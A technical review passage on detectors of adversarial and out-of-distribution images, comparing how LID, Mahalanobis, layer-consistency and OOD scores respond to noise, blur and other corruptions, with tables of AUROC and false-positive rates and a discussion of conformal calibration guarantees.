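A detector that learns from labelled examples can learn to accept noise. Ma and colleagues trained theirs on clean images, adversarial versions of them and noisy versions of them. They labelled the adversarial images as suspicious and the clean and noisy ones as harmless. They reasoned that classifiers have to cope with random noise, so a detector should not mistake it for an attack.

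For each adversarial image, they made a noisy one that differed from the original by the same amount. For most attacks, they added Gaussian noise of equal L2 size. For JSMA, they picked as many random pixels as the attack had changed and set each to its minimum or maximum value. The detector therefore couldn't do well just by measuring the amount of change.

Ma and colleagues took this procedure from the 2017 kernel density work, which also counted noisy images as harmless and reported AUROCs of 90% or more in some cases. In the 2018 Mahalanobis detector, the step called "noise" is a small calculated change that moves the image towards its nearest class, not random noise. Whether the detector learns to tolerate random noise depends on the examples used to set its layer weights. In *AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020), for example, the researchers trained both LID and Mahalanobis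 detectors on a mixture of clean, noisy and adversarial images.

Adding noisy examples helps only if some combination of scores separates noise from attacks. If kernel density is the only score, logistic regression can move the threshold but cannot change the ranking of images, so the effect is the same as recalibration. For CIFAR-10, the LID detector calculated 26 scores, one for each step in the network, using the 20 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 clean images. The regression could then give more weight to layers where noise had little effect.

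LID scores can separate attacks from harmless noisy images in some layers, including the last. In a sample of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the last-layer scores of clean and noisy versions almost coincided, while C&W attacks scored much higher. By that layer, the network has filtered out much of the noise, whereas an attack has changed the network's prediction. In the early layers, LID couldn't separate attacks from harmless images at all.

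The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-10, with equal numbers of clean, noisy and attacked images. FGM is a one-step attack closely related to FGSM.

| Attack | Kernel density | LID | LID, trained only on FGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 64.9% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Basic iterative, stopping once the label changes | 68.4% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| Basic iterative, 50 steps | 98.7% | 99.8% | 91.6% |
| JSMA | 85.8% | 95.9% | 89.9% |
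| C&W | 91.4% | 98.9% | 93.3% |

Ma and colleagues did not report results for noisy images separately, but a minimum can be worked out from the averages. Even if the detector separated C&W attacks from clean images perfectly, its AUROC for separating them from noisy images must have been at least 97.9%. For FGM, the minimum is only 64.8% by the same reasoning. The C&W test of noise tolerance was also easier than it looks, because C&W keeps its changes small and the matching noise was therefore small too.

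The researchers also discarded every image that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Miller and colleagues found that such images may look more suspicious than others, so the FPR in practice could be higher than in these tests.

### The cost of needing example attacks

This remedy requires the designer to choose both the attacks and the noise in advance. A detector trained on Gaussian noise has no examples of blur or compression, and matching the size of the noise to that of the attack leaves larger disturbances untested. These experiments also use the same kind of noise in training and testing, so they don't show how well the detector tolerates other kinds.

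LID also does worse on attacks it wasn't trained on. In the table above, training only on FGM reduced AUROC by 6 to 8 points for three of the other attacks. More recent comparisons show much larger drops. Yun and colleagues tested LID alongside their own detector, which looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. They measured LID's AUROC on the same attacks with and without those attacks in its training. One of these attacks, Square, finds its changes by random search, without calculating gradients.

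| Dataset and attack | Attack included in training | Attack left out |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 73.6% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 68.0% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Square | 85.9% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 99.2% | 90.3% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 98.1% | 52.6% |

On ImageNet, LID's detection of PGD fell from nearly perfect to little better than guessing, so an operator who looked only at the first column would badly overestimate the protection. Even when trained on PGD, LID detected it poorly on CIFAR-10 in tests by Yun and colleagues, who used a much deeper network than the one in the 2018 tests.

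Mahalanobis detectors may carry over better to new types of attack. In the 2020 analysis, one trained on FGSM also worked well against other types, including C&W. But training either detector on examples of an attack doesn't guarantee that it will detect that attack well. Dolatabadi and colleagues designed an attack that uses a model of natural images to make its changes less conspicuous. Both detectors were trained on examples of it, but on CIFAR-10 the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 66.9% against it, compared with 98.0% for an older attack, and LID had 57.6%, compared with 78.7%.

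### Deep neural rejection

Other distance-based detectors don't use example attacks. In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) attached a small classifier, called a support vector machine, to each of three layers of a network. Each classifier compares an image's features with those of selected training images and gives each class a score that falls as the distance between them grows. A fourth support vector machine combines these scores, and the system rejects the image if no class scores above the threshold.

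These detectors need only ordinary training images as examples. Sotgiu and colleagues set the threshold to reject 10% of clean MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, twice the usual 5% target. They then attacked the system with full knowledge of the detector. As they gradually increased the L2 size of the attack, the share of images rejected rose and then fell.

The rejection rate rises because small changes push an image out of its own cluster into the empty space between classes. With larger changes, the attack can move the image into another cluster, where the detector accepts it as normal. A high rejection rate for small changes is therefore no evidence that the detector will catch large ones. Random noise isn't aimed at another cluster, so there is less reason to expect its rejection rate to fall again, but the study didn't test random noise.

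*FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern, and also tested the detectors against attackers who didn't know about them. On MNIST, most detectors' rejection rates rose again at the largest perturbations, because these attackers pushed the images through the other class's cluster and into the empty space beyond it.

Both studies use the forgiving rule described in the first section, so rejecting a slightly changed image counts as a success. In the *FADER* tests, measured accuracy therefore went up when the attack was small, although the classifier might have labeled some of the rejected images correctly without the detector.

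The main aim of *FADER* was speed. A support vector machine may keep thousands of training images for comparison, so Crecchi and colleagues replaced it with a network that learns where to put a fixed number of reference points. For the three-layer detector on CIFAR-10, this cut the number of reference points from 25,555 to 900, and accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 89.2%. On MNIST, the number fell from 11,527 to 560, and accuracy rose from 96.1% to 98.9%. Most of these accuracies are above 90%, which would be impossible if the 10% of clean images that the detectors reject counted as errors.

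## A layer-consistency detector tested at rising noise levels

A detector that compares the layers of one network with each other can work without stored training images or example attacks. Yun and colleagues, whose results on clean CIFAR-10 images appear in earlier sections, built one that learns only from harmless images, without their labels. They first posted the work in 2025 and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The revised version gives rejection rates for three sizes of random noise and five other changes to the images, whereas the 2017 ensemble test used only one noise size.

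An attack changes the pixels only slightly but has to change the final answer, so the change must grow somewhere inside the network. Yun and colleagues assume that it grows sharply at a few layers and stays roughly level at the rest. To check this, they tested twelve combinations of dataset and network, and used harmless crops, flips and noise to set a limit on the growth at each layer. Attacks exceeded at least one limit 87.5% of the time, compared with 3.6% for harmless changes. This check requires the original image, which a detector in use doesn't have, so the detector has to rely on two indirect signs.

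### Recovery testing

In recovery testing, small networks learn to rebuild the features of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. If zₖ stands for the features of layer k and rₖ for the rebuilt version, the error is eₖ = ‖zₖ − rₖ‖². The score combines the errors of all m rebuilt layers:

**RT = (ln m − H) × ln(average error)**

H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax turns them into shares that add up to 1. When all the errors are equal, H is ln m and the score is zero. When one layer has nearly all the error, H is close to zero. For example, errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give a score of 0, while errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5, which have the same average, give 0.78.

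Yun and colleagues explain why an attack should raise the error with an inequality. Using plain distances instead of squared ones,

**new error ≥ movement of layer k − movement of its rebuilt version − old error**

If a layer changes a lot and its rebuilt version hardly changes, the error must be large. This inequality holds for any change to the image, not only an attacker's, so random noise that disturbs an early layer and fades before the last one would also raise the error. Leaving the earliest layers out of the score may help, but recovery testing still tolerates noise only if the noise barely changes the remaining layers.

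### Logit-layer testing

The network's final outputs, called logits, have no later layer from which to rebuild them. For these, the detector transforms the image slightly and compares the change in the output with the change in the inner layers. It uses up to six transformations, which it learns from harmless images. They are meant to shift the inner features while leaving the prediction alone. The score for one transformation is

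**LT = ln(H × output change / feature change)**

H is the entropy of the original prediction, so it is high when the classifier is unsure. The feature change is the average squared movement of the layers' features. The output change is the squared distance between the probabilities for the transformed image and a prediction that gives the originally predicted class a probability of 1. Suppose the classifier calls an image a cat, and after the transformation gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. The output change is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If "cat" drops to 0.4 and "dog" rises to 0.6, the output change is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. With the other two quantities unchanged, the score rises by ln 36, or about 3.6. The detector averages the scores over all the transformations.

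The entropy factor raises the score of any image near a boundary between classes, including harmless images that are ambiguous. But the detector needs this factor, because the score's AUROC against PGD on CIFAR-10 dropped from 98.6% to 59.4% when Yun and colleagues removed it.

### Combining the two scores

The two scores have different scales, so the detector converts each to a percentile among harmless images and then to the matching point on a standard normal curve. The 50th percentile becomes 0 and the 97.7th becomes 2. The final score is the sum of the two squared values. If the two values were independent, 5% of clean images would score above 5.99.

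Because the scores are squared, unusually low values also raise the total. A value at the 2.3rd percentile becomes −2 and adds 4, the same as one at the 97.7th. The detector can therefore reject an image because the layers agree unusually well or because the classifier's confidence is unusually high.

The combined score had an AUROC of 99.4% against PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 68.0% at best for LID.

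### Random noise at three sizes

Yun and colleagues set the detector's thresholds on clean images, then applied them to images with random noise of size 4, 8 and 32 on the usual 0–255 colour scale. They kept only the images for which the classifier's prediction stayed the same after the noise was added. The table gives the share of these images that the detector rejected.

| Noise size | Threshold set for 1% FPR | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
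|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.93% | 4.77% | 9.27% | 23.03% | 46.26% |
| 8/255 | 1.05% | 4.46% | 8.04% | 19.60% | 41.15% |
| 32/255 | 12.38% | 17.51% | 22.16% | 35.99% | 57.85% |

At the two smaller noise sizes, the detector rejected no more noisy images than clean ones, apart from a negligible rise in one cell. The 2017 ensemble rejected 39.2% of CIFAR-10 images with noise of at most 0.02 (between 4/255 and 8/255), although both detectors had an FPR of about 5% on clean images. Some of the difference arises because Bagnall and colleagues counted every noisy image, while this test counted only selected ones.

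The selection probably also explains why the rejection rate falls at 8/255. Noise is most likely to change the prediction for images near a boundary, and the entropy factor gives those images high scores even without noise. Discarding them leaves an easier set than the clean one used to set the threshold. The sweep therefore can't show whether slight noise is harmless to the detector or whether losing the hardest images hides its effect.

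Some of the images kept because their prediction did not change had the same wrong label before and after the noise, and rejecting those would be useful. Some of the discarded images went from a right label to a wrong one, and rejecting them would also prevent errors. The results include neither the benefit of these rejections nor the number of correct answers lost across all noisy images.

Yun and colleagues don't report how many images they discarded. Suppose noise of 32/255 changed one prediction in five. The retained 80% would contribute 0.8 × 17.51% = 14.0 percentage points to the overall rejection rate, and the discarded 20% could add between 0 and 20 points. The rate for all noisy images would be between 14% and 34%.

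At 32/255, the rejection rate rises by 8 to 13 percentage points at every threshold in the table. These figures fit better if roughly one noisy image in eight gets a very high score and the rest change little than if noise raises every score by the same amount, as in the first section's worked example. A uniform shift large enough to take the rate from 5% to 17.5% would take it from 1% to only about 5%, and from 50% to about 76%.

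Raising the threshold is therefore a poor remedy. Moving from the 5% setting to the 1% setting only reduces rejections of these noisy images from 17.5% to 12.4%. In another of Yun and colleagues' tests, the same change cut the detection rate for FGSM attacks from 86.8% to 57.7%. Rejecting only 5% of the noisy images would require an even higher threshold, so the detector would catch less than 58% of those attacks, unless the attacked images were also noisy and scored higher as a result.

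The sweep also tested no noise sizes between 8/255 and 32/255, so the rate could start to climb anywhere in that range.

### Blur, pixelation and other changes

In a separate test, Yun and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and a network with 110 layers. They trained the detector on 40,000 images and used another 5,000 to set the percentiles. They set the threshold on half of the 10,000 test images and measured the FPR on the other half. The next table shows the results on changed images, first with the threshold from clean images and then with a new one from 5,000 images changed in the same way.

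| Change to the images | FPR at the clean threshold | FPR after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

The brightness and contrast changes were mild, while the noise and pixelation were severe. The false positive rate (FPR) for Gaussian noise is twice the highest FPR in the sweep at the same setting. The noise may have been stronger, and Yun and colleagues don't mention selecting these images by the classifier's prediction. They report only the FPR for these images, so we don't know how accurately the classifier labels them. Rejecting four out of five heavily pixelated images may be sensible if the classifier mislabels most of them, but if it still labels most of them correctly, the system is losing most of its useful answers.

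### The guarantee behind the threshold

The 5% target has a mathematical guarantee, which holds for any number n of calibration images. The scoring rule must be fixed before calibration, and the n calibration scores and the next harmless score must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. With the threshold from the first section, the k-th lowest calibration score for k = (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, the chance of rejecting the next harmless image is at most α. The proof takes two lines:

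1. The next score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
2. The detector rejects only the n + 1 − k ranks above k, so the chance is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this may not satisfy an operator who has only one set. An unlucky set affects every later image, because the detector applies the same threshold to all of them. Across calibration sets, the FPR follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. Its standard deviation is close to √(α(1 − α)/n).

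With 5,000 calibration images and a 5% target, the standard deviation of the FPR is 0.31 percentage points. Measuring the FPR on another 5,000 images adds about the same variance again, which raises the standard deviation to 0.44 points. Yun and colleagues measured 5.58% on clean images, about 1.3 standard deviations above the target, so chance alone could explain the excess.

Lower FPR targets need more calibration images. To keep the standard deviation of the true FPR to a tenth of the target, an operator needs about 1,900 images for a 5% target and 9,900 for a 1% target. An operator can also set the target below the highest acceptable rate. With 1,000 calibration images, a 4.1% target keeps the true FPR below 5% for about nine calibration sets in ten, but the detector misses a few more attacks.

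### Why the guarantee fails when the images change

The proof's first line doesn't hold if the calibration images are clean and the next one is noisy. The noisy image's score is then more likely to rank near the top, so the chance of rejecting it can exceed α.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, derived a limit on the damage for prediction intervals, whose guarantee has the same proof. It uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For a detector with a fixed threshold, "the score is above the threshold" is one such event, so

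**FPR on changed images ≤ FPR on clean images + total variation distance between their scores**

The total variation distance runs from 0 to 1. The FPR rose from 5.58% on clean images to 35.00% with Gaussian noise and 78.78% with pixelation, so the distances must have been at least about 0.29 and 0.73. At those distances, the limit gives an operator very little protection. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), one of several attempts to get a usable limit, explains that no method can guarantee the target for arbitrary changes, and that total variation is impractical to estimate without knowing the two distributions.

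The FPR depends on how much the detector's scores change, not on how much the images change. Barber and colleagues note that a large change in the data may produce only a small change in the one number calculated from it. A change in brightness can therefore alter every pixel and still leave the FPR at 5.22%.

When conditions drift slowly, as when a camera's images get grainier over months, Barber and colleagues suggest giving recent calibration data more weight. This reduces the harm from older data, and the original guarantee still holds if nothing has changed. An abrupt change, such as a new camera, leaves no recent data to rely on.

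### What recalibration does and does not restore

If the calibration images have the same noise or pixelation as the images in use, the scores are exchangeable again. After this recalibration, all five rates in the corruption test returned to between 4.50% and 5.36%. The guarantee ensures this result, so it isn't evidence that the detector is good. A detector that gave every image a random score would also reject about 5% of harmless images after recalibration, and it would catch only about 5% of attacks.

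Yun and colleagues don't report the detection rate at each new threshold, so we can't tell how many more attacks the detector misses after recalibration. For pixelation, the increase could be large. Raising the threshold cut the share of pixelated images flagged from 79% to 5%, but any attack that scores between the old and new thresholds now gets through.

Changing the threshold also doesn't change how the detector ranks images. Yun and colleagues kept the percentiles from clean images when they recalibrated. The revised detector caps these percentiles, so an image beyond the range of the clean ones gets the same value no matter how far beyond it is. If pixelation and an attack both push a recovery score past that range, the detector can no longer use that score to distinguish them. Yun and colleagues say that larger changes to the images or the network may require recomputing the percentiles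 or retraining the parts that rebuild the layers.

The operator also has to notice that the images have changed, perhaps by testing them in batches with some allowance for natural variation, and then find harmless examples. Images collected from live use may include attacks, and *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why this tends to make a detector reject fewer harmless images than intended. Suppose 2% of the calibration images are attacks and all of them score higher than the harmless ones. A threshold that cuts off the top 5% then removes all the attacks but only about 3% of the harmless images. This threshold is higher than the operator intended, so more attacks pass below it when the detector is in use.

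### The cost on clean images

As the first section showed, the detector rejects some correctly classified images even without noise. The table compares its correct-and-accepted rates on clean CIFAR-10 images with its detection rates for attacks that change each colour value by at most 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks.

| FPR on clean images | Correct-and-accepted rate | FGSM detected | PGD detected | C&W detected | AutoAttack detected |
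|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 92.49% | – | – | – | – |
| 5% | 88.7% | 84.8% | 99.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| 10% | 84.7% | 94.1% | 99.7% | 96.5% | 89.9% |
| 25% | 71.7% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 91.9% |

At an FPR of 5%, the system loses 3.8 points of correct answers and avoids 1.2 points of errors, or about three correct answers lost for each error avoided. Raising the FPR from 5% to 25% loses another 17 points of correct answers and avoids another 3 points of errors, or nearly six correct answers lost for each further error avoided. The stricter threshold helps little against PGD, which the detector already catches almost every time. It helps most against FGSM, and two-thirds of that gain comes from raising the FPR from 5% to 10%.

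These attackers did not know about the detector. Yun and colleagues also tried Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed to fool the classifier and the detector together. With changes of up to 8/255, the system rejected or correctly labelled only 33.7% of the attacked images at an FPR of 5%, and 80.8% at an FPR of 50%. An operator who expects informed attackers therefore has a reason to choose a very strict threshold, even though it would reject about half of all clean images.

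### The cost of accepting more kinds of change

Yun and colleagues did measure attack detection in an auxiliary analysis that varied the harmless changes included in the calibration images. It covers the same twelve combinations of dataset and network as their check on growth between layers, and uses the largest growth from one layer to the next instead of the recovery score. Measuring that growth requires the clean version of each image, which a deployed detector doesn't have. The figures therefore show how the choice of calibration images can affect detection, but not how well the real detector would perform.

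Each row of the table uses 5,000 calibration images and a 5% target.

| Calibration images | Attacks detected | FPR on crops | FPR on flips | FPR on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops only | 96.12% | 5.00% | 26.61% | 22.31% |
| Horizontal flips only | 97.76% | 23.68% | 5.00% | 23.27% |
| Noise only | 79.83% | 65.60% | 54.25% | 5.01% |
| All three | 88.41% | 5.61% | 4.26% | 4.80% |

Calibrating on a single kind of change protects only images with that change. Pooling all three brings every FPR close to the target. Compared with calibrating on crops alone, pooling lowers the average FPR over the three kinds of change from 18% to 5%, but raises the share of attacks missed from 3.9% to 11.6%. That would usually be worthwhile for a system that receives few attacks and many altered images.

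Calibrating on noise alone gives the lowest detection rate in the table and by far the most false alarms on crops and flips. The calibration images in this analysis set the percentiles as well as the threshold, so changing them altered the scores themselves. A higher threshold alone would have reduced false alarms along with detection. If recalibrating on noisy images also changes the percentiles, an operator who does it to stop one kind of false alarm could create others and miss more attacks.

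## Out-of-distribution detectors on altered ImageNet photographs

Most of the detectors in the last three sections are meant to catch attacks, whereas an OOD detector is meant to reject pictures of things the classifier never learned. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tested whether OOD detectors respond to new objects or just to a new appearance, and found that appearance often matters more. When they set a detector called ViM to reject 75% of photographs of unseen classes, it also rejected 22% of the ordinary ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. When the ImageNet photographs were altered with noise, blur and similar changes, ViM rejected 85% of the ones the classifier still labelled correctly.

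### Unseen classes that look like ImageNet

A detector can pass many OOD tests without detecting new objects. If the unseen classes come from a different photo collection, it may detect the collection's style instead. Yang and colleagues therefore took their unseen classes from ImageNet-21K, the parent collection of ImageNet-1k. The creators of ImageNet-21K collected all its photographs in the same way and arranged its classes according to WordNet, a hierarchy of meanings.

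They removed the thousand known classes, along with every class above or below one of them in the hierarchy, because a photograph labelled "frozen dessert", for example, may show ice cream, which is a known class. They also removed everything listed under "organism", because the hierarchy has gaps there. It does not connect "herbivore" to "cattle", although pictures of herbivores include cattle.

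Some classes are new only in a narrow sense. A network trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, so a cat is arguably just an unusual animal to it. The researchers used the hierarchy to remove such cases. They also compared 13,831 pairs of related classes by hand and dropped those that people can't tell apart, such as "aqualung" and the known class "scuba diver". This left 31,807 images from 637 classes, mostly manufactured objects and food, so the results may not apply to unseen animals.

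### Five scores and how noise raises them

All the tested scores use the last part of the network, where each class output fᵢ is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's features z plus a constant. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

**Maximum softmax probability** is the confidence score from the first section, with its direction reversed. With pᵢ as the probability of class i, it is

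**MSP(x) = 1 − max pᵢ**

Noise or blur can weaken the features that support the correct class. The network's output for that class then falls towards its outputs for the other classes, and its confidence drops. For example, if the outputs for three classes are 4, 1 and 0, the score (one minus the largest softmax probability) is 0.06. Halving all three outputs raises the score to 0.26, although the predicted class stays the same.

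**Energy** uses the overall size of the outputs:

**Energy(x) = −ln Σ exp(fᵢ)**

Softmax depends only on the differences between outputs, so when one output is much larger than the rest, moderately shrinking them all barely changes the top probability. Suppose the outputs are 20, 5 and 5, and blur halves them to 10, 2.5 and 2.5. The top probability falls only from almost 100% to 99.9%, while the energy score rises from −20 to −10. A detector that rejects high-energy images can therefore reject an image that the classifier still labels with near certainty.

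Some evidence suggests that poor image quality weakens features. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that feature vectors tend to be shorter (have a smaller norm) for unseen images, and that in face recognition this length reflects image quality. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) supports the related familiarity hypothesis, that detectors mainly respond to the absence of familiar features. A blurred photo of a dog and a photo of an unknown object can both lack the features found in a sharp photo of a dog.

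**ReAct**, which Sun, Guo and Li introduced in 2021, limits each feature to a maximum c before calculating the energy:

**ReAct(x) = −ln Σ exp(f̄ᵢ), where the outputs f̄ᵢ come from min(z, c)**

The limit exists because unseen objects sometimes produce a few extremely large features. But it can lower the output for a damaged image of a known object. Suppose five features, each with weight 1, support "dog", and the limit c is 1. In a clear photograph all five equal 1, so the output for "dog" is 5. Blur changes them to 3, 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The output would be 4.6 without the limit but is 2.6 with it, because the limit cuts the strong feature from 3 to 1, so it can no longer make up for the three weak ones.

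**ViM**, short for virtual-logit matching, adds an imaginary "unknown" class. It first finds the directions in which the training features vary most. The part of an image's features that lies outside those directions is the residual r, and its length, multiplied by a constant α, becomes the output of the extra class. The score is that class's softmax probability:

**ViM(x) = exp(α‖r‖) / [exp(α‖r‖) + Σ exp(fᵢ)]**

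Noise can raise this score by lowering the real outputs or by pushing features into directions where the training images hardly vary, which also inflates a Mahalanobis score. For example, if the real outputs are 20, 5 and 5 and the extra one is 17, the score is 0.05. If noise then lowers the top output to 17 and raises the extra one to 19, the score rises to 0.88. The classifier's own confidence, which ignores the extra class, stays above 99.99%.

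**Nearest neighbour** compares the image with stored training images. It scales each feature list to length 1, giving u = z/‖z‖, and measures the distance to the k-th closest training image:

**KNN(x) = ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖**

Because of the scaling, weakening every feature by the same proportion has no effect. But noise and blur affect some features more than others, which changes the list's direction. If the angle to the k-th closest training image grows from 10 degrees to 30, the distance rises from 0.17 to 0.52.

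### Art and photographs at the same visual distance

Unseen objects might be hard to detect only because they resemble ImageNet more closely than altered pictures do. To check this, Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, origami and other renditions of 200 known classes. They measured each image's distance from the closest ImageNet-1k photograph, using a network trained without labels on a different photo collection. They then divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by this distance.

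For each group, they calculated the AUROC for distinguishing its images from ordinary ImageNet photographs. Groups further away were easier to detect, as expected. But at similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected renditions of known classes more easily than photographs of unseen ones.

The researchers fitted a straight line to each dataset's results. For energy, the fitted AUROC at distance zero had a 95% confidence interval of 85.0% to 87.4% for ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% for ImageNet-OOD. The intervals for ViM and ReAct were also separate, but those for softmax overlapped. The gap at distance zero represents the gap at other distances only if the two lines have similar slopes. The groups also included renditions that the classifier got wrong, which an operator might want to reject.

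A single photograph of an ostrich avoids that problem. A ResNet-50, a widely used image network, labelled it correctly with almost 100% confidence. All the tested scores rated it as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Yang and colleagues then zoomed in on the photograph. The prediction stayed the same and confidence was still 98%, but the rankings fell:

| Score | ImageNet-OOD images rated less familiar than the zoomed ostrich |
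|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.3% |
| Energy | 83.7% |
| ViM | 61.6% |
| ReAct | 61.4% |

The published drops are 38.4% for ViM and 39.6% for ReAct, though the table's figures imply 38.6 points for ReAct. At a threshold that rejects 75% of the unseen-class images, ViM and ReAct would reject the zoomed ostrich photograph, while energy and softmax would accept it. One photograph isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

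### Correct answers rejected on corrupted images

ImageNet-C applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital changes to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. Yang and colleagues compared the scores that seven detectors gave these pictures with the scores they gave pictures of unseen classes from ImageNet-OOD. All seven rated a large share of the corrupted pictures of known classes as more suspicious than the pictures of unseen classes. The same was true of corrupted pictures that the classifier labelled correctly.

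They then set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD and counted how many correctly labelled images it rejected.

| Detector | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Highest output | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |
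| Nearest neighbour | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

Each row uses one threshold, so the differences within a row come from the images. Softmax, the simplest detector, rejected the fewest correctly labelled images among the corrupted images and renditions. ViM did nearly as well as softmax on clean photographs but much worse on corrupted ones. Three detectors rejected more correctly labelled ImageNet-C images than unseen objects. ViM caught 75% of unseen objects, fewer than the 85% that a detector would catch by rejecting 85% of all images at random.

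Raising the threshold would let through some correct answers that are now rejected, but these three detectors would have to accept most of the unseen objects before it helped much. However, the comparison uses corrupted images of known objects and clean images of unseen ones. If the same bad camera had taken both, the unseen objects might also score higher.

### Nine detectors and thirteen networks

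Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k. The table gives the average AUROC. In the first three columns, the targets are images of unseen classes and the harmless images are of known classes. Max-Cosine uses the angle between an image's features and each class's weights. ASH-B removes many of the weaker features and sets the rest to the same value.

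| Detector | Clean known images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Correct answers against all others, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 86.9% |
| Highest output | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 83.1% |
| Max-Cosine | 80.7% | 55.4% | 36.3% | 84.8% |
| ASH-B | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 81.0% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 82.5% |
| ReAct | 63.4% | 41.4% | 35.0% | 65.7% |
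| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 65.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 55.0% |

On ImageNet-C, no detector did much better than guessing. On ImageNet-R, all nine scored below 50%, so they usually rated a drawing or toy version of a known object as more suspicious than a photograph of an unknown one. The same was true of sketches.

On an older test, OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from another collection, two newer scores, ViM and ASH-B, beat softmax by 4.3 and 5.5 percentage points. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM's lead disappeared and ASH-B fell slightly behind. Among the images on which the scores disagreed most, ViM tended to flag those that looked like textures and ASH-B flagged those with text. This may explain their lead on OpenImage-O, because a change of collection could help both scores even without any new objects.

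In the last column, the detector should instead accept only images that the classifier labels correctly, and reject both unseen objects and misclassified images of known classes. Softmax performs best on this task. Using the highest output improves the detection of unseen objects by 0.7 points, but mainly because it accepts more misclassified images of known classes. Its AUROC for separating those images from unseen objects is 61.8%, against 54.7% for softmax. It is slightly worse than softmax at separating correctly labelled images from unseen objects, with an AUROC of 86.3% against 86.9%.

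Feature distance also did worse than confidence at finding mistakes in a small test on clean CIFAR-10 images. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) measured AUROCs of 92.3% for softmax confidence and 82.2% for distance to the average features of the predicted class. Combining distance with two confidence scores gave 88.1%, still lower than softmax alone. The test used one network and a simpler distance than Mahalanobis.

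### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random parameters has learned no classes, so a detector attached to it should rate all images as equally anomalous. Yang and colleagues tested this with seven detectors on five untrained ResNet-50 networks, using ImageNet-OOD and the strongest noise and blur in ImageNet-C. The AUROC was close to 50% for ImageNet-OOD, as expected, but above 50% for blurred images and below 50% for noisy ones. The detectors therefore rated blurred images as more anomalous than ordinary photographs, and noisy images as less anomalous.

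Two other network designs gave similar results, except for ViM on one of them. A likely reason for these results is that random filters respond to contrast between neighbouring pixels, which blur removes and noise adds. The test shows that corruption can change these scores even when the network hasn't learned to recognise objects. But it doesn't explain why detectors on trained networks reject noisy photographs, since noise had the opposite effect here.

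### Rejection as corruption gets stronger

The rejection rates above combine different severities, and their thresholds depend on the unseen-class images. An operator would usually set the threshold on clean images and keep it fixed. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports results for this situation, although it studies a different problem. Its system returns every class whose softmax probability reaches a threshold, chosen so that the right class is among those returned for 90% of clean ImageNet images. If no class reaches the threshold, the system returns nothing, which amounts to rejecting the image by maximum softmax probability.

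They give no rejection rate for clean images, but it can't be much above 10%, because every rejected image counts as one missing the right class. The table shows part of their results on ImageNet-C. "Right class returned" is a share of all images, and the system sometimes returns other classes along with the right one.

| Corruption | Rejected, severity 3 | Right class returned, severity 3 | Rejected, severity 5 | Right class returned, severity 5 |
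|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 6.3% | 84.1% | 10.3% | 74.6% |
| JPEG compression | 8.5% | 77.2% | 18.4% | 52.2% |
| Pixelation | 11.2% | 68.5% | 25.8% | 37.1% |
| Fog | 14.3% | 62.9% | 26.4% | 36.0% |
| Contrast | 17.1% | 60.0% | 75.7% | 5.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 20.1% | 50.9% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Defocus blur | 26.8% | 50.0% | 49.7% | 22.9% |
| Glass blur | 32.6% | 27.8% | 50.0% | 14.1% |

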